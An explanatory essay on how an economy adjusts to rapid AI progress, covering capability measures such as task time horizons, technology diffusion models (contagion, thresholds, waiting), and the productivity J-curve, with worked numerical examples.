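# How an economy adjusts to rapid AI progress, and why the change may be slow at first and then fast

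## What it means for change to be slow and then fast

Transition dynamics is economists' term for the path an economy takes from its state before a change to its state after full adjustment. Here, the change is rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI), which lets computers do a growing part of the work that until recently only people could do. Output, wages and employment may take a long time to respond. According to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), technologies such as electrification and semiconductors went through an average of 25 years of slow growth before they had a profound effect on productivity. Whether AI will repeat that pattern, and how sharp the shift from slow to fast would be if it does, is still disputed.

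At the end of 2026, AI capabilities seem to be advancing much faster than the economy is growing. One common measure of capability is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It is the length of task, measured in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. (An agent is an AI system that works through a job in many steps, using software tools.) In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a horizon on software tasks of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for the model that followed it two and a half months later, though the second estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By November the best models had reached about a working week, and the horizon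 was doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. US output per hour, meanwhile, grew by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter, compared with an average of 2.2% a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

These facts do not contradict each other, but it takes some vocabulary to see why.

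### Technologies, tasks and output

A general-purpose technology is one that most industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries using it. Steam, electricity and computing are the usual examples. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI appears to meet all three criteria because adoption is high and rising, the core models are improving quickly, and AI is prompting inventions in related products such as coding assistants and chips. Diffusion is the spread of such a technology among its possible users and uses over time.

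Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, which are units of work that a person or a machine can do. An insurance clerk, for example, reads a claim, checks it against the policy, phones the claimant and decides on a payment. Automation means that a machine takes over a task from a person, such as when software does the checking instead of the clerk. With augmentation, the clerk still does the checking but finishes it faster with the software's help.

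Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that within tasks the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. A firm will tend to hand over a task soon after the machine becomes cheaper than a person, so the saving may be close to nothing at first. If the machine's productivity keeps growing 3 points a year faster, its productivity advantage will reach about 80% after twenty years.

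Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because people work with more equipment, which is why economists also track total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for. In growth rates, the usual calculation is:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour share × growth of hours)

The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers. Suppose it is 60%, and that in one year output grows by 3%, hours by 1% and capital by 4%. Labour productivity then grows by 2% and TFP by 0.8%. If companies also build data centres, so that capital grows by 6% and output by 3.8%, labour productivity growth rises to 2.8% but TFP growth stays at 0.8%. An investment boom can therefore raise labour productivity growth, the more familiar measure, before anyone has learned to use AI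 well.

### Four quantities that need not move together

AI capabilities, AI adoption, measured productivity and employment are separate quantities, and much confusion comes from treating news about one as news about another.

Capability alone is hard to measure. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. The human used for comparison is like a new hire or outside contractor, who lacks an experienced employee's background knowledge. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results, whereas most jobs involve other people and have no such clear test of success. Performance is also uneven within the range a model supposedly covers. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a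 third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Models appear less capable in trials on real work than on benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark estimates in METR's units with data from OpenAI and Google on the use of AI inside those companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the benchmark estimates from an index of other tests, which may explain part of the gap, but its direction is consistent with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities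 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still reports that capabilities are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

Companies use AI to different degrees, from merely paying for access, to having staff consult it now and then, to rebuilding a process around it. Executives told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that businesses are spending billions of dollars on access and that most have not worked out what to do with it. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing rapidly, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

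Even when AI is used effectively, the gains can be hard to find in national productivity figures, because the tasks it helps with may be a small part of the economy. A tool that saves 40% of the time on tasks that take up 5% of all working hours saves 2% of hours in total. If its adoption takes five years, it contributes 0.4 percentage points a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly bring up AI when they discuss productivity with investors, although the effect is not clear in aggregate data. This may be partly because the gains are still too small to stand out, and partly because executives like to tell investors that their AI spending is paying off. Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent pickup in US productivity mostly to factors that predate generative AI.

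Employment has no fixed relation to productivity either. If a firm needs a third fewer hours for each unit and sells 50% more units, its total hours do not change. If its sales stay flat, its total hours fall by a third. A company might also stop hiring for work that it expects agents to take over, in which case employment would change before productivity did. In the third quarter of 2026, US output grew at an annual rate of 4.9% with no increase in hours, and payrolls grew by only 63,000 jobs a month. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggests that the surge in productivity could explain the weak hiring. But productivity is output divided by hours, so anything that holds down hours while output grows will raise it, whether or not AI is involved.

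Pay can rise while the labour share, workers' part of income, falls. This happens when pay per hour grows more slowly than the value of output per hour. In the US, the labour share was 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That figure alone is not enough to tell how much of the decline, if any, is due to AI.

### Three shapes with the same beginning

"Slow, then fast" fits at least three different curves.

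Adoption typically follows an S-curve. The number of users rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off when hardly anyone is left to join.

In a productivity J-curve, measured productivity first falls and later rises relative to true productivity. The curve comes from investment in intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form, such as redesigned processes, training and software. Many national accounts miss much of this investment. If staff spend a year reorganising their department, the statistics include their hours but leave out the value of what they produced, and the payoff enters the figures later.

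With accelerating growth, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and nothing in the curve requires it to level off. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* uses a distinction from the economists Trammell and Korinek between two strong forms. In one, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In the other, called a singularity, output becomes infinite at a finite date. That is physically impossible, so the useful question is whether such an equation could describe a brief period well before physical limits take hold. Explosive growth is less extreme. It means finite but very fast growth, commonly put at around 30% a year, or about ten times the world economy's present rate.

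The numbers below are invented. Each is the percentage by which AI has raised measured output per hour above what it would otherwise have been.

| Year | S-curve | J-curve | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| 15 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 19.8 |
| 20 | 16.4 | 10.0 | 88.9 |
| 25 | 19.1 | 12.5 | 398.8 |

The S-curve levels off at 20% and gets halfway there in year 15. In the last column, the gain starts at 0.22% and grows by 35% a year indefinitely, so the growth rate of the whole economy keeps rising. In the J-curve column, the true gain is a steady half a percentage point every year. The measured figure misses most of it at first, and the spurt between years 6 and 10 comes from the measurement catching up, not from faster progress in the technology. With heavier investment at the start, the column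 would begin below zero, forming the hook of the J.

Through year 6, the columns never differ by more than 0.1 percentage points. Real data are far less precise. In December 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised one quarter's annualized productivity growth from 3.6% to 4.9%, which changes the level of output per hour by about 0.3%. The J-curve is slightly ahead of the other two in year 10 but finishes last.

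The resemblance between the S-curve and accelerating growth is a matter of algebra. The standard formula for an S-curve, the logistic, is

gain = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where L is the ceiling, m the year in which the curve is halfway there, and k its speed. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible beside the other term, and the formula reduces to roughly L·e^(−km)·e^(kt), which is plain exponential growth. The ceiling and the midpoint enter only through the single product L·e^(−km), so early data cannot separate them. If the ceiling in the table were 40% instead of 20%, and the midpoint came 2.3 years later, the first three rows would be the same to one decimal place. METR runs into this problem with its time horizons. It fits an exponential to them, partly because growth has shown no sign of slowing and partly because, with only the left side of a logistic to go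 on, tiny differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings.

The three curves can also all hold at once, because they can describe different quantities. The share of firms that use AI cannot exceed 100%, so adoption must eventually level off. Output per firm could keep accelerating after that, and a J-curve in the statistics could hide the early part of the acceleration. Evidence that adoption is slowing would therefore not be enough to predict what happens to growth.

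### Three views of what comes next

On the gradual view, AI will add modestly to growth for decades, as firms, workers and institutions adapt at their usual pace. On the delayed view, growth will accelerate a great deal, but only after a long wait, because the tasks people still do will limit total output. On the fast view, AI will take over enough work, including research, for growth to accelerate within years.

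The gradual and delayed views are closer in the near term than they sound. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws on *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), which is also the main statement of the delayed view. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will end 150 years of stable US growth at about 2%, but also that the large gains have to wait until machines do the vast majority of the tasks that now limit output. In an abstract of Jones and Tonetti's paper, included in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), growth accelerates over 75 years, yet output in 2040 is only 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. Someone reading the statistics in 2035 might have trouble telling this path from the gradual one.

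Economic statistics that show little change are also weak evidence against the fast view. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) notes that automation at a constant pace, say 1% of tasks every year, produces slow growth at first and extremely fast growth towards the end. The disagreement is over how long the slow period lasts. The paper argues that it can last long only if AI that can automate the entire economy needs far more computing power and data than AI that starts to speed up growth. It considers such a gap unlikely to prevent explosive growth, while supporters of the delayed view expect the last tasks to take much longer to automate.

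The early path of output cannot show which of these views is right, so other evidence is also needed. Formal models show what would have to be true for each path to occur. The histories of steam, electricity, computers and tractors provide examples of adjustments that are complete or nearly so, though none of those technologies could take over the work of inventing its successors. Studies of individual firms and workers can isolate the effect of AI, but only where somebody has already adopted it. Official statistics cover the whole economy, but they are published late and then revised. Forecasts by economists and AI researchers include judgements about capabilities that do not exist yet, but their record so far is a reason for some caution.

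## How a new technology spreads among its users

Firms that could all use the same technology often adopt it years apart. Some may not know yet that it works. Others know, but would lose money on it at today's price. Others would make money on it now, but expect to make more by waiting. Economists have built models for each of these reasons, and all of the models can produce an S-curve. They differ in who adopts first, what would speed up adoption, and what happens when the price falls quickly, as it does with AI.

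### Contagion

In the contagion model, firms learn about a technology from other firms that already use it. Let a be the share of firms that have adopted. If firms meet at random, the chance that a meeting pairs a user with a non-user is proportional to a(1 − a), which gives

da/dt = κa(1 − a)

The constant κ (kappa) reflects how often firms meet and how often a meeting leads to adoption. Adoption is slow at first because few users can tell others about the technology, and fastest when half the firms have adopted it.

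Dividing both sides by a(1 − a) and integrating gives

ln(a / (1 − a)) = κt + constant

so the ratio of users to non-users grows at the same rate, κ, from beginning to end. At 10% adoption the ratio is 1/9, and at 90% it is 9, or 81 times as high. Getting from one to the other takes ln(81)/κ years, which is about 4.4/κ.

Suppose that 1% of firms use a technology and κ is 0.3. Adoption is only about 10% after eight years, then 55% after sixteen and 93% after twenty-four. κ stays at 0.3 throughout, though someone looking at the figures in year 8 might conclude that firms were reluctant, and someone looking in year 16 might conclude that an event had changed their minds.

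Productivity lags a little further behind. The economic historian David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, considers a technique that needs fewer hours for each unit of output. If D is the share of output that firms make with it, and β the fraction of hours it saves, switching to it raises labour productivity at the rate

β(dD/dt) / (1 − βD)

If the technique halves the hours and D follows the curve above, productivity growth from switching is 0.15% a year at the start and 1.4% in year 8. It peaks at about 5% a little after year 16, about a year after adoption is fastest, and then falls back towards zero. David compares diffusion to "a fire that consumes its own fuel". Diffusion alone can make growth slow and then fast, but growth stays fast only if there are further inventions.

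The classic case is hybrid corn, which seed producers make by crossing inbred lines. In Iowa, its share of the corn acreage rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940 (Griliches, 1957, *Hybrid Corn*), which corresponds to a κ of about 1. Griliches fitted logistic curves to data from 31 states and 132 smaller districts, and described each area by when adoption began, how fast it spread and the share at which it levelled off. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each area, and seed companies tended to go first where they expected the most profit. Once suitable seed was on sale, farmers generally switched faster where they had more to gain.

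Sutch (2008) reports in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* that the share in the US as a whole rose from 0.1% in 1933 to 96.3% in 1960. A logistic through those two points has a κ of only about 0.4. David points out that combining areas that started at different dates stretches the curve. National figures on AI could similarly hide industries that switch within a few years.

Griliches called the choice of curve "somewhat arbitrary". According to David, the contagion argument came from Edwin Mansfield, who in 1961 wanted a reason for fitting the same curve to industrial machinery. Word of mouth may not have been the main cause even for corn. Sutch argues that hybrids had no clear economic advantage when farmers planted in 1936. He attributes the early sales to a campaign by the Department of Agriculture, whose secretary had founded the largest hybrid seed company, and the later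 sales to the droughts of 1934 and 1936 and to better varieties. If he is right, adoption followed a smooth curve even though two droughts and improving seed helped drive it. In *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"* (1998), Griliches recalls that he was not entirely happy with a formula in which adoption depended only on time, and that he tried one in which it depended on rising yields and falling seed prices.

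The Bass model, published in 1969, adds users who adopt without any prompting from earlier ones:

da/dt = (1 − a)(p + qa)

Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, call p the innovation parameter and q the imitation parameter. If p is zero, the equation is the logistic again, with q in place of κ. If q is 0.3 and p is 0.003, adoption takes about eight years to rise from zero to 10%. With p ten times as high, it takes less than two and a half years. Advertising or press coverage that raises p can therefore remove most of the slow beginning, even if users influence each other no more than before.

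### Thresholds

David drew a different explanation from the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine that cut grain and saved harvest labour. Inventors patented reapers in 1833 and 1834, but farmers did not buy many until the mid-1850s. According to the Richmond Fed, the traditional explanation was the rise in wheat prices during the Crimean War, but David argued that most farms had been too small. A reaper cost the same whether it cut ten acres or a hundred, so it paid for itself only above a certain acreage. This threshold fell as harvest wages rose relative to the reaper's price, while farms grew as grain production moved to the Midwest. McCormick, one of the inventors, also improved his design in 1845. In David's account, smaller farmers had good reason not to buy a reaper even if they knew about it.

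Hybrid corn had thresholds too. David notes that a farmer might need fertiliser tanks, more water, better weed control and enough credit to survive a bad harvest in order to get the full yield. Some farms could afford these more easily than others.

In a threshold model, the share of users who adopt is the share whose size exceeds the threshold. As the threshold falls, it passes through the whole distribution of sizes. Let R be the size that only a tenth of users exceed, divided by the size that nine-tenths exceed. If the threshold falls by a fraction d every year, then

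years from 10% to 90% adoption = ln(R) / −ln(1 − d)

| R | Years if the threshold falls 10% a year | 30% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 28.4 | 8.4 | 4.3 |
| 200 | 50.3 | 14.9 | 7.6 |

For the same fall in price, users of similar size adopt at almost the same time, while users of very different sizes adopt over decades, or at least many years. Before that, there may be a long period when nobody adopts because even the largest user is still below the size threshold for adoption.

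David shows that the threshold model gives exactly a logistic curve when firm sizes follow a log-logistic distribution. If the threshold falls 30% a year and R is 186, adoption goes from 10% to 90% in 14.6 years, the same as in the contagion example. So the shape of an adoption curve is not enough to tell the two processes apart. David suspects that size explains some of Mansfield's results, since the link Mansfield found between profitability and speed came from machines with high fixed costs. The distinction matters in practice because publicity can speed up contagion but doesn't help a firm that is too small to adopt.

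### Fixed costs for each task

The reaper argument depends on the machines having been hard to rent, as David thinks they were. If ten neighbours can share one reaper, the size of each farm matters much less. The same issue comes up with AI, where the fixed cost is often the cost of adapting a system to a task.

Suppose a manufacturer pays people $1 to inspect each part. A vision system could do it for 10 cents, but adapting the system to the manufacturer's needs costs $90,000 a year. The system saves 90 cents a part, so a manufacturer must inspect more than 100,000 parts a year to save money. If running the system were free, that threshold would fall only to 90,000. If adapting it cost half as much, the threshold would fall to 50,000, and if fifty manufacturers shared one system and split the original $90,000 equally, each would need 2,000 parts. Cheaper use of AI may therefore do little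 for small firms as long as adapting it remains expensive.

Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, build such costs into a model of automation and apply it to computer vision. They start from US firms' use of vision systems in 2023 and assume that computing costs keep falling as recent estimates suggest. They project that 23% of firms will use the technology by 2035, and that these firms, which tend to be large, will account for 60% of employment. Scale explains about 63% of the variation between tasks in AI's advantage over people. That figure was about three-quarters in the March 2026 draft, so it is somewhat sensitive to the details of the model. In that draft, real output is only about 7% higher by 2075, which illustrates how much faster adoption can grow than output, at least for a single kind of AI.

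In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) examine which of 420 vision tasks are worth automating now. They surveyed 3,778 workers and experts about the accuracy each task requires and estimated the cost of reaching it. If each firm has to develop its own system, the work worth automating accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks. The share is far higher if one provider serves the whole economy. Most of the saving at the firm level comes from partial automation, because raising accuracy from good to nearly perfect can cost many times more than reaching a good level.

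These estimates probably overstate the barrier for some uses of language models. Li and colleagues acknowledge that firms increasingly start from general models that are already good enough for certain tasks. Shared services should lower the barrier further. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* predicts that these services and cheaper deployment will bring in smaller firms.

### Waiting

A firm above its threshold may still have a good reason to delay buying. Suppose a system costs 100 to install today, the cost falls 30% a year, and the system brings in 15 a year once it is running. Ignoring interest, the firm gives up 15 and saves 30 by waiting one year. By waiting a second year, it gives up another 15 and saves 21. A third year would save only 14.7, slightly less than the 15 it would lose, so the firm installs the system after two years.

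If the system is useful until year 10, the totals are as follows.

| Year of installation | Cost | Benefits to year 10 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 150 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 70.0 | 135 | 65.0 |
| 2 | 49.0 | 120 | 71.0 |
| 3 | 34.3 | 105 | 70.7 |
| 4 | 24.0 | 90 | 66.0 |

Installing at once would have been profitable, but waiting adds 21 to the gain. David, who worked on this problem with Trond Olsen in the 1980s, gives the general rule that a firm should wait as long as the benefit it loses is smaller than the interest it saves plus the fall in price. At 5% interest, the firm in the example would wait three years instead of two.

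Identical firms would all reach this point on the same date and adopt the technology as fast as suppliers could deliver it. Differences between firms spread adoption over time. A firm that gains 35 a year from the technology would install it immediately, while one that gains 8 a year would wait until year 4.

A faster fall in price can delay adoption. If the cost fell by only 10% a year, waiting would save 10 and lose 15, and the firm would install at once. It also follows that a slowdown in technical progress could set off a rush to adopt. Suppose firms learn in year 1 that the cost, now 70, will fall by just 10% a year from then on. Another year's wait would save them 7, so they stop waiting and buy. (There is a limit to this. At 90% a year, the cost is down to 10 after one year, and there is little left to wait for.)

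So far we have assumed that the price falls regardless of how many firms buy. Often, though, it falls because producers gain experience from sales, so each firm waits for others to buy. David shows that adoption in such a market can stop partway or never start, even if an initial push would have made it self-sustaining.

### What the models predict for AI

Under contagion, the falling price of AI matters only by making the technology more attractive to firms that hear about it. Most managers have surely heard of AI by now, but they may still have to learn from other firms how to make money from it in their own line of work, such as processing insurance claims or checking drawings. Adoption would then move through industries one at a time, starting slowly in each and spreading from firms with a working example to those that can observe it.

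Price matters more in the threshold model. Large firms that repeat the same task many times should automate first. If the cost of adapting AI falls quickly, smaller firms should follow within years, and similar firms should do so at roughly the same time. If only the cost of running the models falls, smaller firms may wait much longer.

Companies will probably delay expensive AI projects most. Waiting makes sense when installation is getting cheaper, or when a company would have to rebuild its system for next year's models. A company that pays for AI by the month gains little by waiting, because it can cancel. A falling charge per use is no reason to delay either, because a company that has already installed a system also pays the lower charge. Companies would therefore use AI lightly for some years and then reorganise around it at about the same time.

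Carollo and colleagues found that most firms use AI lightly, which is consistent with thresholds, waiting or slow learning. We could better tell these explanations apart if the cost of installing AI stopped falling. Adoption by contagion would continue, since firms would still be learning from each other. Adoption through thresholds would stop unless wages rose or firms grew, while firms that had been waiting for a lower cost would buy.

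### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

Forecasting AI adoption by fitting an S-curve to the number of users so far, without studying the causes, is unreliable. Early data fit logistic curves with very different ceilings, and real adoption may not be logistic at all. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) construct S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Even perfect data from that period would fit a ceiling just over twice the latest figure or one a hundred times higher. If early users differ from everyone else, data on them may also give no indication of when, or whether, the majority will join.

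The errors tend to be underestimates. As *Forecasting* (2020) explains, a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* reports that estimated ceilings are often close to the latest number of adopters. In data on twelve innovations, when the observed number of adopters grew by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%. In simulations, the estimate could be 20% too low even when the data came from a Bass model. Forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic had similar errors. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million infections. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

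Griliches could estimate ceilings more easily for corn because many of his curves were nearly complete. He chose each ceiling with a crude method, trying different values on graph paper until the points formed a straight line.

The ceiling on adoption can also change. In a threshold model, it is the share of users who will find the technology worth buying at the lowest price it ever reaches, which depends on future inventions. Knudson (1991), in *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models*, found that a logistic curve with a flexible ceiling fitted the spread of semi-dwarf wheat in the US better than one with a fixed ceiling. Wheat varieties improved slowly compared with AI. A ceiling estimated from today's AI users would mostly reflect the tasks that current systems do well and cheaply enough, and it could be out of date after the next large improvement.

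## Investment that comes before the gains: the productivity J-curve

A firm that pays for access to an AI model may have to rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and build new software before it gains much, whereas a farmer who switched to hybrid corn could harvest it the same year. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995) includes this follow-up work in its definition of a general-purpose technology. Progress in the technology makes research and development (R&D) more productive in the industries that use it, but each industry still has to do that R&D and invent its own complements, meaning the products, processes and skills that make the technology useful there.

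### Why the investment starts late

An AI supplier and its customers depend on each other's inventions, but each gets only part of the return on its own. Suppose an insurer could redesign its claims department around AI for $60 million, and the redesign would be worth $100 million to the insurer and its AI supplier together. If the supplier's prices capture half of that value, the insurer would spend $60 million to get $50 million, so it doesn't go ahead. The two companies together would gain once the redesign was worth more than $60 million, but the insurer waits until it is worth $120 million. If the value grows 10% a year, the delay is just over seven years. The supplier has a similar problem, because its customers keep part of the benefit when it improves the model.

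Users in different industries also affect each other. If the insurer spent more on AI, the supplier would have more reason to improve its model, and hospitals and law firms would benefit too. The insurer doesn't consider those benefits when deciding how much to spend. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg therefore expect ordinary markets to produce too little innovation, too late. A large early customer or a long-term contract may help, since the supplier and its customers can then count on each other's investment.

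### Sowing and reaping

In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, Helpman and Trajtenberg (1998) modelled a whole economy in which a new technology is useless until somebody has developed enough components for it, because components made for the previous technology do not fit. In the first phase, firms keep producing with the old technology while some workers leave production to develop the new components. Output falls during this phase, according to a later summary of the model in *The dynamic effects of general purpose technologies on Schumpeterian growth*. In the second phase, firms switch to the new technology, component development continues, and growth takes off. The cycle starts again with the next technology.

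For example, take 100 workers who each produce 1 unit a year with the old technology. Five of them leave to develop components for a new technology, and together they finish five a year. With n components, a worker using the new technology produces 0.2√n units a year, which only matches the old technology once there are 25 components. Output therefore stays at 95 for the first five years, even though development proceeds at a steady pace. It rises to 104 in year 6, with 30 components, and to 134 in year 10, with 50.

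In this example, everybody switches on the same date. In a second paper, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (1998), Helpman and Trajtenberg model industries that adopt the technology one after another. Each adoption brings a slow phase and then a fast one, and sustained growth comes only at the end of the sequence. Some historical evidence supports a slow start. In *General purpose technologies* (2005), Jovanovic and Rousseau found that US productivity growth tended to be lower in the eras of electrification and information technology than in other periods.

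In the example, output falls by 5% only if we leave out the components. If statisticians valued them at what the developers could otherwise have produced, output would stay at 100. National accounts include some investment of this kind, such as software and formal R&D, but miss most retraining and reorganisation.

### How uncounted investment distorts productivity

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, worked out what this omission does to measured TFP. They add two things to the usual calculation. One is the stock of intangible capital, U, which helps firms produce. The other is the new intangible capital that firms create each year, I, with a price of φ (phi) per unit. True output is then

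Y + φI = A\* × F(K, U, L)

where Y is measured output, K measured capital, L hours of work and A\* true TFP. The function F gives the output that the three inputs produce together. Let η (eta) be the uncounted share of true output, φI / (Y + φI), and let s be the income from intangible capital as a fraction of measured output. Writing g for a growth rate and A for measured TFP, the error is

g(A) − g(A\*) = η × [g(A) − g(I)] + (1 − η) × s × g(U)

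The first term is negative when intangible investment grows faster than measured TFP, as it usually does when a technology is new. It reflects the work staff put into reorganising, which is not counted as output. The second term is positive as long as the intangible stock is growing. Staff with better training and procedures produce more, and because statisticians do not measure that capital, they attribute the extra output to TFP. This term is small at first because there is little intangible capital.

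Suppose an economy's output is 100 and true TFP grows 1% a year. Hours and measured capital stay constant, so measured TFP grows at the same rate as measured output. Firms then start reorganising around a new technology. Each unit of intangible capital they create raises annual output by 0.2 from the following year onwards, and none of it wears out.

| Year | Uncounted investment | Intangible capital at start of year | Measured TFP growth (%) | Measured TFP relative to true TFP (%) |
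|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.4 | −2.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.6 | −2.7 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 1.8 | −1.9 |
| 6 | 4 | 14 | 1.8 | −1.1 |
| 7 | 4 | 18 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| 8 | 4 | 22 | 1.8 | +0.5 |
| 9 | 4 | 26 | 1.8 | +1.2 |
| 10 | 4 | 30 | 1.8 | +2.0 |

The last column shows the J-curve. In year 4, the first term of the formula is −0.95 percentage points and the second is +0.58, so measured growth is about 0.4 points too low. By year 6, investment has stopped growing, so the first term is close to zero. The second is +0.75, and measured growth is 0.8 points too high.

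Measured growth triples in year 5 because firms stop increasing their investment, not because the technology changes. If intangible assets wore out, as they do in reality, firms would eventually spend the whole 4 a year replacing them. The stock would then stop growing, and measured growth would return to 1%.

True TFP growth is 1% in every row. The extra output in the later years is real, and people can consume it, but it is a return on what firms gave up earlier.

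### Finding the missing capital in share prices

To apply the model to real data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues needed a formula with fewer unknowns. Statisticians often calculate capital's share of income as whatever is left after paying workers, so they attribute the earnings of intangible capital to measured capital. If both kinds of capital grow at the same rate, which the paper assumes for lack of better data, the correction is

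g(A\*) = (1 − η) × g(A) + η × [g(I) − g(K)]

Suppose uncounted intangible investment is 5% of true output and measured total factor productivity (TFP) grows 1% a year. If intangible investment grows 8% a year and capital grows 3%, true TFP growth is 1.2%. If both grow 3%, true TFP growth is 0.95%. So the official figure is too low only if intangible investment grows faster than capital by more than the measured TFP growth rate, which is one percentage point in this example.

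Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the size of the intangible investment from stock market values. If investors value a company at more than the assets on its books, it presumably owns something that the books leave out. The working paper version, first released in 2018, uses about 268,000 yearly observations of listed US companies from 1962 to 2017. Each dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about $1 of market value, and each dollar of R&D capital with about $2.70, or $2.20 after allowing for lasting differences between companies. They had no comparable data on computers and software, so they relied on earlier research that found about $12 of market value for each dollar of computer capital. They rounded this down to $10, which implies $9 of intangible assets for each dollar of computer capital.

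With these corrections, US TFP was 11.3% above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Software accounts for most of the difference, adding about 12% by the start of 2017. Computer hardware added about 3%. R&D made almost no difference, even though it comes with large hidden assets, because companies had invested in it at a steady rate for decades, so the two errors cancelled out.

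A higher level of TFP does not explain why its growth slowed after 2004:

| | Official TFP growth (% a year) | Adjusted TFP growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 1.63 | 2.20 |
| 2005–2017 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Slowdown | 1.23 | 1.49 |

The correction makes the slowdown slightly worse. It also makes the boom of 1995–2004 harder to explain as the upswing of a J-curve, because hidden software investment was still growing so fast in the late 1990s that it lowered measured TFP growth by up to about 1.25 percentage points a year. If these estimates are right, mismeasurement made the boom look smaller in those years than it was.

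The paper found small but growing effects for AI. US output grew 0.55 points a year more slowly in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007, a shortfall of about $107 billion in 2017. Companies' visible investment in AI was $26–39 billion in 2016. To account for the shortfall, they would have had to make $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment for each visible dollar. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider that plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when companies spent much less on AI. I think even the 2017 calculation is generous.

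Under the paper's own formula, a constant amount of hidden investment lowers the level of measured output once and then has no further effect on its growth. Hidden investment would have to rise by about $107 billion every year to keep growth 0.55 percentage points lower year after year.

### Learning inside new plants

Growth could respond slowly to a new technology even if the statistics were perfect, because people need time to learn how to use it. *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy* (Atkeson and Kehoe, 2007) presents a model in which manufacturers can use a new technology only in a newly designed plant. Each plant starts with the best design of its year and improves with practice, some plants more than others. The owner closes a plant when a new one with the latest design looks more profitable. A steam-powered factory whose staff have spent decades perfecting it can outperform a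 new electric one, and the owner is then right to keep it open.

Atkeson and Kehoe infer how much plants learn from how many people they employ. In their model, a plant that becomes more productive hires workers until its output per worker is no higher than elsewhere, so learning raises its employment. In US census data for 1988, 20-year-old plants as a group employed more than seven times as many people as new ones. Atkeson and Kehoe conclude that plants keep learning for at least 20 years.

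They then simulate an economy in which the designs of new plants suddenly start improving faster in 1869, by enough to raise long-run growth in output per hour from 1.6% to 3.3% a year. Growth takes 50 years to rise by one percentage point, and the new plants take 46 years to reach half of total output. US factories took about as long to get half their mechanical power from electricity. If plants do not learn on average, growth rises by one percentage point in five years, and the new plants reach half of output in four. Other economists had used the productivity of plants at different ages to estimate learning, and had found much less of it. With their estimates, the two changes take eight years and six years.

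The model also explains why manufacturers kept investing in steam for decades after electric power became available. They were still learning to run their existing plants better, so they kept expanding them. Atkeson and Kehoe say models such as Helpman and Trajtenberg's do not explain this continued investment.

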